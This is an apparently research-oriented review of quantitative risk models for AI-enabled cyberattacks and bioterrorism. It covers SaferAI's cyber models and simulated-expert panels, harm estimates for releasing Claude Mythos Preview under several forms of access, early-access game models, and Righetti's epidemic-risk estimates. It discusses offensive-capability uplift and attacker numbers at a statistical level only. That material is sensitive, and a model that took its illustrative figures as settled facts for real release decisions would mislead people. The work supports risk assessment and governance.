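Here f is the probability density of harm. Delta is 0 if learning the input's value would not change f. Suppose harm is equally likely to be high or low, and learning the input would make one of these 90% likely and the other 10%. Each probability changes by 0.4, and half the sum of the two changes is 0.4, so delta is 0.4.

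### The most uncertain input and the one that matters

A global measure doesn't depend on where the break-even point is, so the input that ranks first may have little effect on the decision. Suppose the four estimates are the same, but a regulator allows at most $1.5 billion of added harm. Investigators know that at most 600 criminals could use the model this way, and there may be far fewer. The loss per success is less uncertain.

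| Input | Estimate | Range | Expected harm across the range | Can it flip the decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attackers | 500 | 50 to 600 | $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion | No |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $1.4 million to $3.2 million | $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion | Yes |

The number of attackers contributes more uncertainty than losses do, whether measured in dollars or as a ratio. But nearly all of it is about whether the release is even safer than it looks, so a developer with time for one more study should look at losses first. The number of attackers still matters a little, because with 600 attackers a loss of $2.5 million per success would reach the limit.

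The two rankings can also differ because an analyst measured the uncertainty in total harm, when the decision depends on added harm. Suppose an estimated 5,000 criminals would attack anyway, though the true number could be anywhere from 2,000 to 12,000, and the release adds 500 more without helping the others. Total harm could be anywhere from $5 billion to $25 billion, almost entirely because the number who would attack anyway is uncertain, but the release adds $1 billion in every case.

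### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed public attempt to carry errors through an AI risk model comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure.

Each risk model has the four factors from the start of this section. Murray and colleagues break the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume an attack fails if any step fails. They first estimate each factor without AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

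The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one of the nine risk models, the ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates twice, giving ranges and reasons. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different security specialists.

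The human experts' answers had problems that couldn't be seen from their stated ranges. One expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure a third of its size. Experts should have given wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

SaferAI put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to total harm. A computer then samples from the network, and within each draw it uses the same expert's estimates for all the factors.

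Sampling one expert at a time can change the decision. Suppose one expert expects 100 successful attacks at $1 million each, and another expects 1,000 at $10 million each. Their totals are $100 million and $10 billion, with a mean of $5.05 billion. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, half the draws would combine one expert's number of attacks with the other's loss per attack and give $1 billion, and the mean would fall to about $3 billion. If releasing the model had a benefit of $5 billion, the expected loss would exceed the benefit under the first method, which favors withholding, but not under the second, which favors release. SaferAI's method keeps each expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across factors, but it treats the remaining errors in the factors as independent and can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

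Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors and found that they contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total harm, so there is no obvious place to start reducing that uncertainty. If four independent factors contribute equally to an error factor of 10, learning one of them exactly only reduces the error factor to 7.3. Because the deltas are for total harm, they don't show which factor could reverse a decision about added harm.

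No factor consistently accounted for the increase in harm from AI either. The best AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder some attackers, but part of the decrease came from the width of their ranges. Suppose a factor without AI has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 30, which gives a PERT mean of 6.5. If a simulated expert gives 2, 3 and 6 for the same factor with AI, the most likely value rises by half but the mean falls to 3.3. An analyst who compares a wide range with a narrow one can therefore mistake false confidence in the narrow range for a reduction in risk.

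### Simulated and human experts

The small-company ransomware model allows a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps multiply, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some cases more than ten times higher. Three quantities each estimated 55% lower than the humans' figures would produce a gap this large.

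The simulated experts also stated less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. The humans' distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean lay above the middle half of the outcomes. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but eight of the nine models use only the simulated experts' estimates, which were lower and narrower. For those eight, a break-even factor below 10 gives little reassurance.

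*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026; Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. The simulated experts had to predict an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the scores of other systems. The two leading models tested were off by only about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one benchmark score from others is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

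Asking the same AI model to play several experts adds little variety. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise, one AI model playing different roles gave first answers 2.4 percentage points apart, and discussion reduced the gap to 0.5. Different AI models playing the same role gave answers 4.8 points apart, and discussion hardly changed that gap. An analyst who uses simulated experts should therefore use several AI models and look at the answers they give before any discussion.

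The repeat also showed that the simulated experts had misread a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, which is too low by a factor of 3.3. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that the answer was right. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one of the two AI models came within 6% of the human median.

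Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. This is sensible because if every scenario's estimated harm is ten times too low, the ranking is still correct, but a comparison with a dollar limit may be wrong.

### Errors that no input range covers

Sampling covers only the possibilities in the model, and the easiest omissions to forget are entire scenarios. For example, none of SaferAI's nine risk models includes a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, splits that risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. It concludes that worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year if AI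 let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit. The estimate is highly uncertain and rests partly on a small pilot survey, but widening the ranges in SaferAI's models would not have produced it.

Completely new attacks are even harder to model. If nobody carries out an attack today, its harm without AI is zero, and multiplying that by any increase still gives zero. The workshop paper suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to withhold a model, but one below the limit is not a reason to release it, because the true risk could still be over the limit.

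A model can include a scenario but give it the wrong structure. SaferAI treats each step as a success or a failure, although a half-successful intrusion can still do damage. A cautious assumption about one factor doesn't make the whole model cautious. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this about their own cyber calculation, which is conservative about the number of attacks but already includes an increase in the success rate.

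When damage per attack has a heavy tail, experts who describe a typical loss can underestimate expected harm. In the invented case there are 500 successful attacks a year, costing $2 million each. Suppose one success in 10,000 gets out of control and does $50 billion of damage. That would happen about once in 20 years, so experts drawing on recent incidents might never have seen it. Including it raises expected harm from $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year and lowers the break-even factor from 5 to 1.4. Murray and colleagues recognise that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and suggest modelling the extremes separately instead of expecting experts to include them in a range.

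Defenders and attackers also respond to each other. SaferAI held defences fixed because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue that attackers and defenders race to deal with. In a simulation where AI made attackers four times faster and left defenders unchanged, the rate of successful attacks more than quadrupled. The simulation used illustrative numbers, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

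A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that such effects are a reason to ask experts directly for the total. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it, and if losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence or governments will step in. Experts can allow for this when they estimate total damage, but not when they estimate a single step. SaferAI replied that experts who give a total may each be imagining a different scenario, and that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier. It also cited older research in favour of splitting the estimate into steps. The commenter's best point was that experts who agree about every factor but disagree about the total must disagree about the model, and averaging their factors hides that disagreement.

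SaferAI would like to use both methods, which seems best. If experts' direct estimate is ten times the product of their factors, at least one of the two is wrong by a factor of more than 3, and the analyst knows to look for something missing from the model's structure.

### Checking a model without outcomes

An insurer can compare a flood model with a century of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, reported losses vary widely between sources. SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents.

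*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests some partial checks. An analyst can test whether the ranking of the factors stays the same when different people supply the estimates. If the ranking changes completely, it isn't worth much. Otherwise the model is at least consistent, though it may still be wrong. Researchers can also test single factors with randomised trials, as Active Site did for novices' laboratory work. A trial of novice hackers could correct the estimated chance of success, but not the estimated number of people who would attempt a real attack.

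The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, which is enough to choose between the safeguards. Weather forecasters also average their models' predictions, giving more weight to the models that have been most accurate. This is harder for AI catastrophes because there are no past outcomes from which to calculate the weights. If some estimates of harm are above the limit and others are below it, an average would hide the difference that matters most to the decision.

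Any check also goes out of date. Workshop participants generally wanted updates when new evidence appeared, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. This works only if someone records the assumptions behind each number, so that people can see which assumptions the new evidence contradicts.

### A network for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine evidence about AI capabilities, attackers and defences into a probability that risk has crossed a threshold. The networks' final variable can be a category such as "low" or "intolerable", whereas SaferAI's networks model particular attacks and end in a sum of money.

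Analysts use Bayes' rule to update that probability when they get new evidence. Suppose they start with a 10% probability that a model's cyber risk is intolerable. The model then passes a hacking test, a result they consider four times as likely if the risk is intolerable as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to 31%. If the model passes a second, equally informative test, the probability rises to 64%. But if both tests measure the same skill, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 31%. A network that leaves out the link between the two tests would still raise it to 64%.

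Analysts enter expert opinion into the network as if it were a set of observations, with more weight for more confident experts. Suppose an expert thinks 20% of phishing attempts succeed, and the analyst counts this as ten observed attempts. If 20 of the next 40 real attempts succeed, the estimate rises to 44%. If the expert is very confident and the analyst counts the opinion as 400 attempts, the estimate rises only to 23%. The calibration studies found that experts tend to be overconfident, so the weights should probably be smaller than their stated confidence suggests.

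A Bayesian network can represent defences explicitly, which SaferAI's models don't yet do in any detail. Analysts can change one variable at a time to see which brings the risk closest to the threshold, or assume that the threshold has been crossed and work backwards to the most likely cause. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. It can also require a huge number of estimates, because a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations.

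Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically needs a lot of historical data. SaferAI's work suggests that the two methods differ less than this implies, since it samples from a Bayesian network using ranges provided by experts. Both methods depend on the same scarce evidence.

The difference in output matters more for a release decision. Like a flip probability, a 31% probability of intolerable risk does not measure how far harm might exceed the threshold, so the developer still needs an estimate of harm on each side of it.

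## Cyberattack risk: which form of release survives the errors

Two papers from July 2026 use uncertain estimates of cyber risk to choose among forms of release. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm that each form would add and compare it with a limit. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) work out how long defenders should have a new model before everyone else gets it. The main example in both papers is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which finds and exploits software flaws far better than earlier models.

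### From $500 billion of cybercrime to a $1 billion limit

The first calculation starts from the cost of existing cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 earlier estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and builds a new one from victim surveys and data on security spending. The total is about $500 billion a year: $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion spent on defence. The 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the true cost could be as little as a fifth of the estimate but is probably no more than double it.

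Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) to the disruption of national infrastructure. For each kind they estimate how many attempts AI would add, and calculate

added harm = added attempts × chance of success × harm per success × exposure multiplier

The exposure multiplier is the harm enabled under one form of release divided by the harm enabled under public access through a service, so it is 1 for a public service. The phishing estimate starts from 80 million attempts a year without AI and adds 20% with it. If the 16 million extra attempts succeed 12% of the time and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, public access to Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year, a 13.6% rise in cybercrime.

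The limit is $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from a California law on AI safety.

| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | 136 times higher |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion | 68 times higher |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | 39 times higher |
| Selected users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | About a third |
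| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under a hundredth |

The multiplier for selected users is lowest for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass identity checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

### Errors of two, three and ten

An error in the $500 billion baseline changes every row by the same factor, while an error in a multiplier changes only its own row. The verdict could change for the three forms above the limit only if their harm is overestimated, and for the two below it only if their harm is underestimated.

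| Form of release | Error that matters | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Estimate too high | $67.9 billion | $45.3 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Public service | Estimate too high | $34 billion | $22.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | Estimate too high | $19.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Selected users | Estimate too low | $0.63 billion | $0.95 billion | $3.2 billion |
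| Internal use only | Estimate too low | Under $0.02 billion | Under $0.03 billion | Under $0.1 billion |

Only the verdict on selected users changes. It survives a threefold error, barely, and fails at 3.2.

Errors in success rates have slightly different effects because the rates can't exceed 100%. If all of them are ten times too high, harm under the three public forms falls by the same amounts as in the table and stays over the limit. If all of them are three times too low, harm under selected access rises to only $0.73 billion, because some rates reach 100% before they triple. If they are ten times too low, it rises to $1.1 billion, just over the limit.

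Two errors at once are more dangerous than one. If the true baseline is $1 trillion, the top of its interval, and the true multiplier is twice the estimate, the risk from selected access is $1.3 billion. The risk from a public service would fall below the limit only if the estimates of two inputs were each more than eight times too high. If two inputs were each overestimated tenfold, the risk from open weights would still be $1.4 billion.

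If the whole estimate has a 90% error factor of 10, the chance that the verdict is wrong is about 0.1% for a public service and 21% for selected users. A developer that accepts the limit and the structure of the calculation therefore doesn't need better data to rule out a public service, but it can't tell from these numbers whether access for selected users is acceptable.

### Multipliers that nobody has measured

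The answer depends on the multipliers, which Anterola and colleagues describe as their own uncited priors. Each multiplier is a term for leaks plus the product of four quantities: the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they keep, how fast they can use it, and the chance that monitoring misses them. If leaks are negligible, selected access exceeds the limit when each of the four quantities is a third higher than assumed.

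About half of the estimated harm under selected access comes from skilled gangs that attack large companies for ransom or data. Their multiplier is 0.009. If it were 0.047 and everything else stayed the same, the total estimated harm would reach $1 billion.

To meet the limit, a developer has to cut exposure to 1.5% of what public access would allow. The filtered service is at 58% and selected access is at 0.5%, so a real programme, with imperfect identity checks and some stolen accounts, could fall on either side of the limit. The target also depends on the baseline. It is 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. An auditor would need to know how often impostors pass the identity checks, users get round the model's refusals and thieves take over accounts. Some of that data may not be public.

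Internal use appears to have a margin of more than 100, but that margin depends on security. If a thief published the weights and this did as much harm as an open release, $135.8 billion a year, a yearly theft risk of 1 in 136 would be enough to reach the limit. On the same assumption, the estimate of less than $0.01 billion for internal use implies a theft risk below about 1 in 13,600. Many thieves would keep the weights to themselves, which would do less harm, but the paper offers no evidence for a risk that low.

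The multiplier of 2 for open weights is also doubtful, because it is the same for every attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But in Anterola and colleagues' calculation, the two least skilled groups of attackers cause 73% of the added harm. If open weights doubled only the harm from the more skilled groups, the total would be about $86 billion instead of $136 billion. If the less skilled groups could also do only 60% as much harm with open weights as with a public service, the total would be $66 billion, slightly below the total for the public service, which would reverse the order of the two most open forms of release. Companies that host open models for paying customers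 would weaken this effect. All of these totals are still far above $1 billion.

### Why the margin is so large

A limit of $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion. As Lukosiute and colleagues point out, any model that raises cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed the limit, yet a rise that small would be undetectable in the data because victims underreport and definitions keep changing. The verdict on public access is robust partly because the limit is so low. With a limit of $50 billion, the break-even factor would be 1.4 instead of 68. A regulator that weighed benefits against harms, with no fixed limit, would allow public access if its benefits exceeded $68 billion a year.

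Most of the estimate also depends little on what Mythos Preview can do. The evidence of its capability comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the model completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues use that 60% as the success rate for skilled gangs, who account for $18 billion of the total. Multiplying the estimated success rates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4% instead, and they leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure reduces the total only to $52.4 billion, and a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion.

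That makes the result insensitive to the best-measured input, but also nearly the same for Mythos Preview as for much weaker models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never completed the simulated attack in ten attempts. Either public access to such models was already about 50 times over the limit, or the assumed 10% to 20% rise in low-skill attacks is too high for them, in which case it may also be too high for Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed capability threshold on the simulated attack rather than on these dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack, because no model before 2026 could.

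The result also depends on the baseline. The calculation compares Mythos Preview with a world without AI. If 98.5% of the misuse would happen anyway, using models that attackers could already get elsewhere, the added harm would fall below $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because it ignores defence, which would lower it. But the figure also counts only extra attempts, and criminals who would attack anyway could use the model to succeed more often. Giving them the same success rates as the new attempts, where those are higher, adds $96.5 billion and brings the total to $164 billion, so the original figure is not an upper bound.

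The other omission is defence. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that $18.25 billion would remain even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attackers. But that calculation only includes defence against new attacks, and defenders might reduce existing crime as well. If the model helped them cut the existing $500 billion by 13.4%, the net harm of public access would fall to the limit. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could reduce cybercrime overall, but say more data is needed to find out. An error factor can't cover that possibility because it only scales the estimate.

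### An annual total and a single incident

The California figure is for damage from one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost at least $1 billion per success: infrastructure disruption ($3 billion) and national-scale compromise ($10 billion). The same inputs imply that public access to Mythos Preview would add 0.0026 successes of these two kinds a year, or about one every 380 years. The release is 68 times over the limit when measured as a yearly total, but it adds only about a 0.3% yearly chance of an incident as large as the one the law describes.

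The second number is even less reliable than the first. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the ten rows so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The rows imply that about seven incidents costing $3 billion or more already happen every year, including more than one that costs $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that WannaCry, a notorious worm outbreak in 2017, cost $10 billion at most. None of the ten rows is a worm, although *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* treats a single $10 billion outbreak as a possibility worth asking experts about. Anyone who cares mainly about catastrophic incidents would need proper estimates for the rare, expensive rows, which contribute almost nothing to the headline figure.

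### Giving defenders a head start

Selected access can be temporary. Landolt and colleagues model a laboratory that can release a new AI model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to everyone else some weeks later. After the laboratory announces its choice, a defender and an attacker compete over one or two software flaws for 48 weeks.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and develop a way to exploit it, and can also learn from a fix that the defender has shipped. Each week a player attempts one step, with a chance of success that depends on which model it has. The attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. This lets Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the final week, finding each side's best move given what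 follows. The laboratory then chooses the window that maximises

payoff = defender's welfare − weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay

The defender's welfare is the damage suffered, counted as negative, less a small cost for each action.

The weekly chances of success show why a head start helps. A step with a 25% chance each week takes four weeks on average, and adding the average times for each step gives the total for a single flaw. The table lists these totals for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the attacker's option of learning from the fix.

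| Choice | Attacker ready to exploit | Defender ships a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders get it | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody gets it | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender's longer list of steps, which Landolt and colleagues give as the reason for the attacker's lead, explains only part of it. With their rates for GPT-4o, the defender would finish first, in about 35 weeks against the attacker's 39. The attacker takes the lead with the newer models because estimated offensive rates rise faster than defensive ones.

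With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues tested this result by randomly varying the weekly chances 150 times for each step from an older model to a newer one and solving the game again with one flaw.

| Older and newer model | Early access is best | Median window | Reduction in attacks |
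|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 87% of draws | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

### What the 150 draws leave fixed

The draws test fairly small errors. An attacker with Mythos Preview has a 26% weekly chance of developing an exploit, and in 90% of the draws this chance is between about 13% and 39%. That range covers an error of a factor of two, but not three or ten. The spread comes from disagreement among five simulated experts, all played by one AI model. It may be too narrow, since the ranges given by simulated experts often missed the true value when Lorenz and Fritz tested them. The draws also treat errors in different steps as independent, so they rarely include the case in which the panel underrates every offensive ability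 at once.

Part of the result follows from the game's rules. Defenders get the new model on the first day under both early access and public release, but attackers get it later under early access, so a head start can't make defenders worse off. Withholding can almost never do better than early access, because giving defenders the model for all 48 weeks causes the same delay and leaves them better equipped. The loss from delay is almost the only thing that can make another option better than early access, and it is the same in every draw.

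Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay. They set it at 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from exploiting one completely unpatched flaw for a week, choosing from the range in which the best early-access window is neither zero nor the maximum. For Mythos Preview, a 24-week delay costs 1.2 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48, so it stops being worthwhile if delay costs 2.9 times as much as assumed. A shorter window could still be worthwhile. When they varied the cost separately, some early access remained best throughout the range they examined.

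The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The best window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks when the calculation includes one flaw and 24 when it includes two, while four-fifths of the random draws give between 9 and 15 weeks. Real defenders face thousands of flaws at once, but the calculation limits their number to stay manageable, and that choice affects the length more than all the uncertainty the draws include.

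The game also assumes that attackers can't get an equivalent model during the window. If they already have one, the head start disappears and only the cost of delay remains, so the best choice is immediate release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes:

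chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the average number of times a year defenders could deploy, λ is the average number of times a year attackers could find a substitute, and τ is the window in years. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders need about 21 weeks on average and attackers about 55. A 24-week window then works 58% of the time. If attackers need only three months, the same window works 37% of the time, and an endless one would work only 38%.

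Commey's full model accounts for the benefits of wide access, the harm from casual misuse, and the fact that a selected group protects less software than defenders everywhere would. It compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with removable safeguards are best in 43.6% of them, early access followed by open weights in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and nearly unrestricted open weights in 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access, for example, is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. At Commey's central values, early access is best, but only by a small margin.

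The 31% can't be fairly compared with the 80% to 95%, because the two models vary different things and offer different choices. But early access looks robust in the first model mainly because that model leaves out the ways a head start can fail. Changing the model's structure affects the result more here than changing the capability estimates.

### What happened when defenders went first

Anthropic tried early access with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a group of large US technology firms and other organisations for defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws that these firms disclosed with those that Chinese firms, which couldn't get the model, disclosed. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported to them.

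The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the share fell only because more flaws were disclosed. There may be a benefit later if defenders fixed flaws that attackers would eventually have found, but a few months of data can't show it. The result does count against the fear that publishing so many fixes would help attackers, at least over those months.

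Mosk acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the firms, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and attacks on Chinese products take much longer to appear in the public record. A second comparison, with large firms outside China, gives similar results for exploitation but ends in May 2026, before Anthropic expanded the programme.

Firms without access may have benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This partly addresses Commey's worry that releasing to a selected group protects too little.

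Mosk's figures also give reason to doubt that a 24-week window is long enough. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the participating firms' disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. Firms may fix some flaws before they disclose them, and the pace may rise, but a game that models only one or two flaws is a poor basis for estimating how long the work takes.

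Early access also leaves much of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate unaddressed. Half of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and from scams that trick employees into sending money, which software patches don't prevent. If a developer gave selected users the model for 24 weeks and then opened it to the public, added harm by the same estimate would be about $37 billion in the first year and $67.9 billion in the second. To stay under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to keep access restricted after the early-access period, or show that defenders had reduced the harm by far more than anyone has yet measured.

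## Biological risk: when safeguards change the answer

Estimates of what AI adds to cybercrime can start from existing losses, but no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. An estimate of what AI adds to that risk has to start from judgements about how many people could cause an epidemic and how many would want to. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts numbers on those judgements. Its model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation.

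### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × share able to make a virus × share who get past other obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four for each of three groups, and how they would change if AI passed two capability thresholds. AI would pass the first if, in a randomised trial, it raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It would pass the second if it helped them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory.

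| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try each year, per million who could succeed | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

In both cases, an attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic (90% range 10% to 40%), and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average (100,000 to 10 million).

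A trial can measure only some of the factors that determine the result. Righetti assumes that more people would try if AI made success more likely, and so doubles the share who try in the two larger groups. With the table's central values, that assumption accounts for 46% of the added risk. One reviewer considered raising these figures but decided this was too speculative.

The share of science graduates who try is uncertain even without AI. Past cases suggest about 0.01 per million a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1. Righetti's range runs from a tenth of the estimate to ten times it. Public records also miss attempts. They show about 0.3 cases a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was above 10. Governments may be able to narrow this range using information outside researchers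 don't have.

Six experts and five superforecasters read a draft of the report and then gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Who estimated | Yearly chance of an epidemic, before | After | Deaths per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
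| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

The medians are close, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers first, and some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap. The estimates of added deaths also agree less well than the estimates of total deaths. Subtracting one median from the other gives 12,000 added deaths for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts. For the experts, the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40%. That can happen because each figure is a separate median, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next.

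### Two versions of the headline result

Two sets of headline figures for this model are in circulation. It is unclear which is later, but the probabilities in the second set match the reviewers' medians.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15%, rising to about 1% | 0.1%, rising to 0.6% |
| Added deaths per year | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Added harm per year | $100 billion | $120 billion |
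| Implied deaths per epidemic | 1.3 million | 2 million |
| Implied value per life | About $8.75 million | $12 million |

The totals differ by only a fifth because the differences between the inputs nearly cancel. The second version has a smaller rise in probability but more deaths per epidemic and a higher value per life. The first version's value per life, $8.75 million, comes from the US emergency management agency. Righetti also mentions a global value of $3 million, which would reduce that version's added harm from about $105 billion to $36 billion with the same forecast.

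Neither version implies the model's own average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. In the first version, this is because Righetti describes 2,000 and 14,000 as expected deaths, when they are the medians of the simulated results. If the results are roughly lognormal, the 90% ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. The added deaths are then 50,000 a year instead of 12,000, and the added harm is about $435 billion.

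The higher figure, 50,000, depends on the worst outcomes. In guidance to reviewers, Righetti takes a distribution of deaths with the same range and shows that cutting it off at 10 million lowers its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. The same cut would lower the 50,000 to about 31,000, still more than twice the headline figure.

### A survey that events overtook

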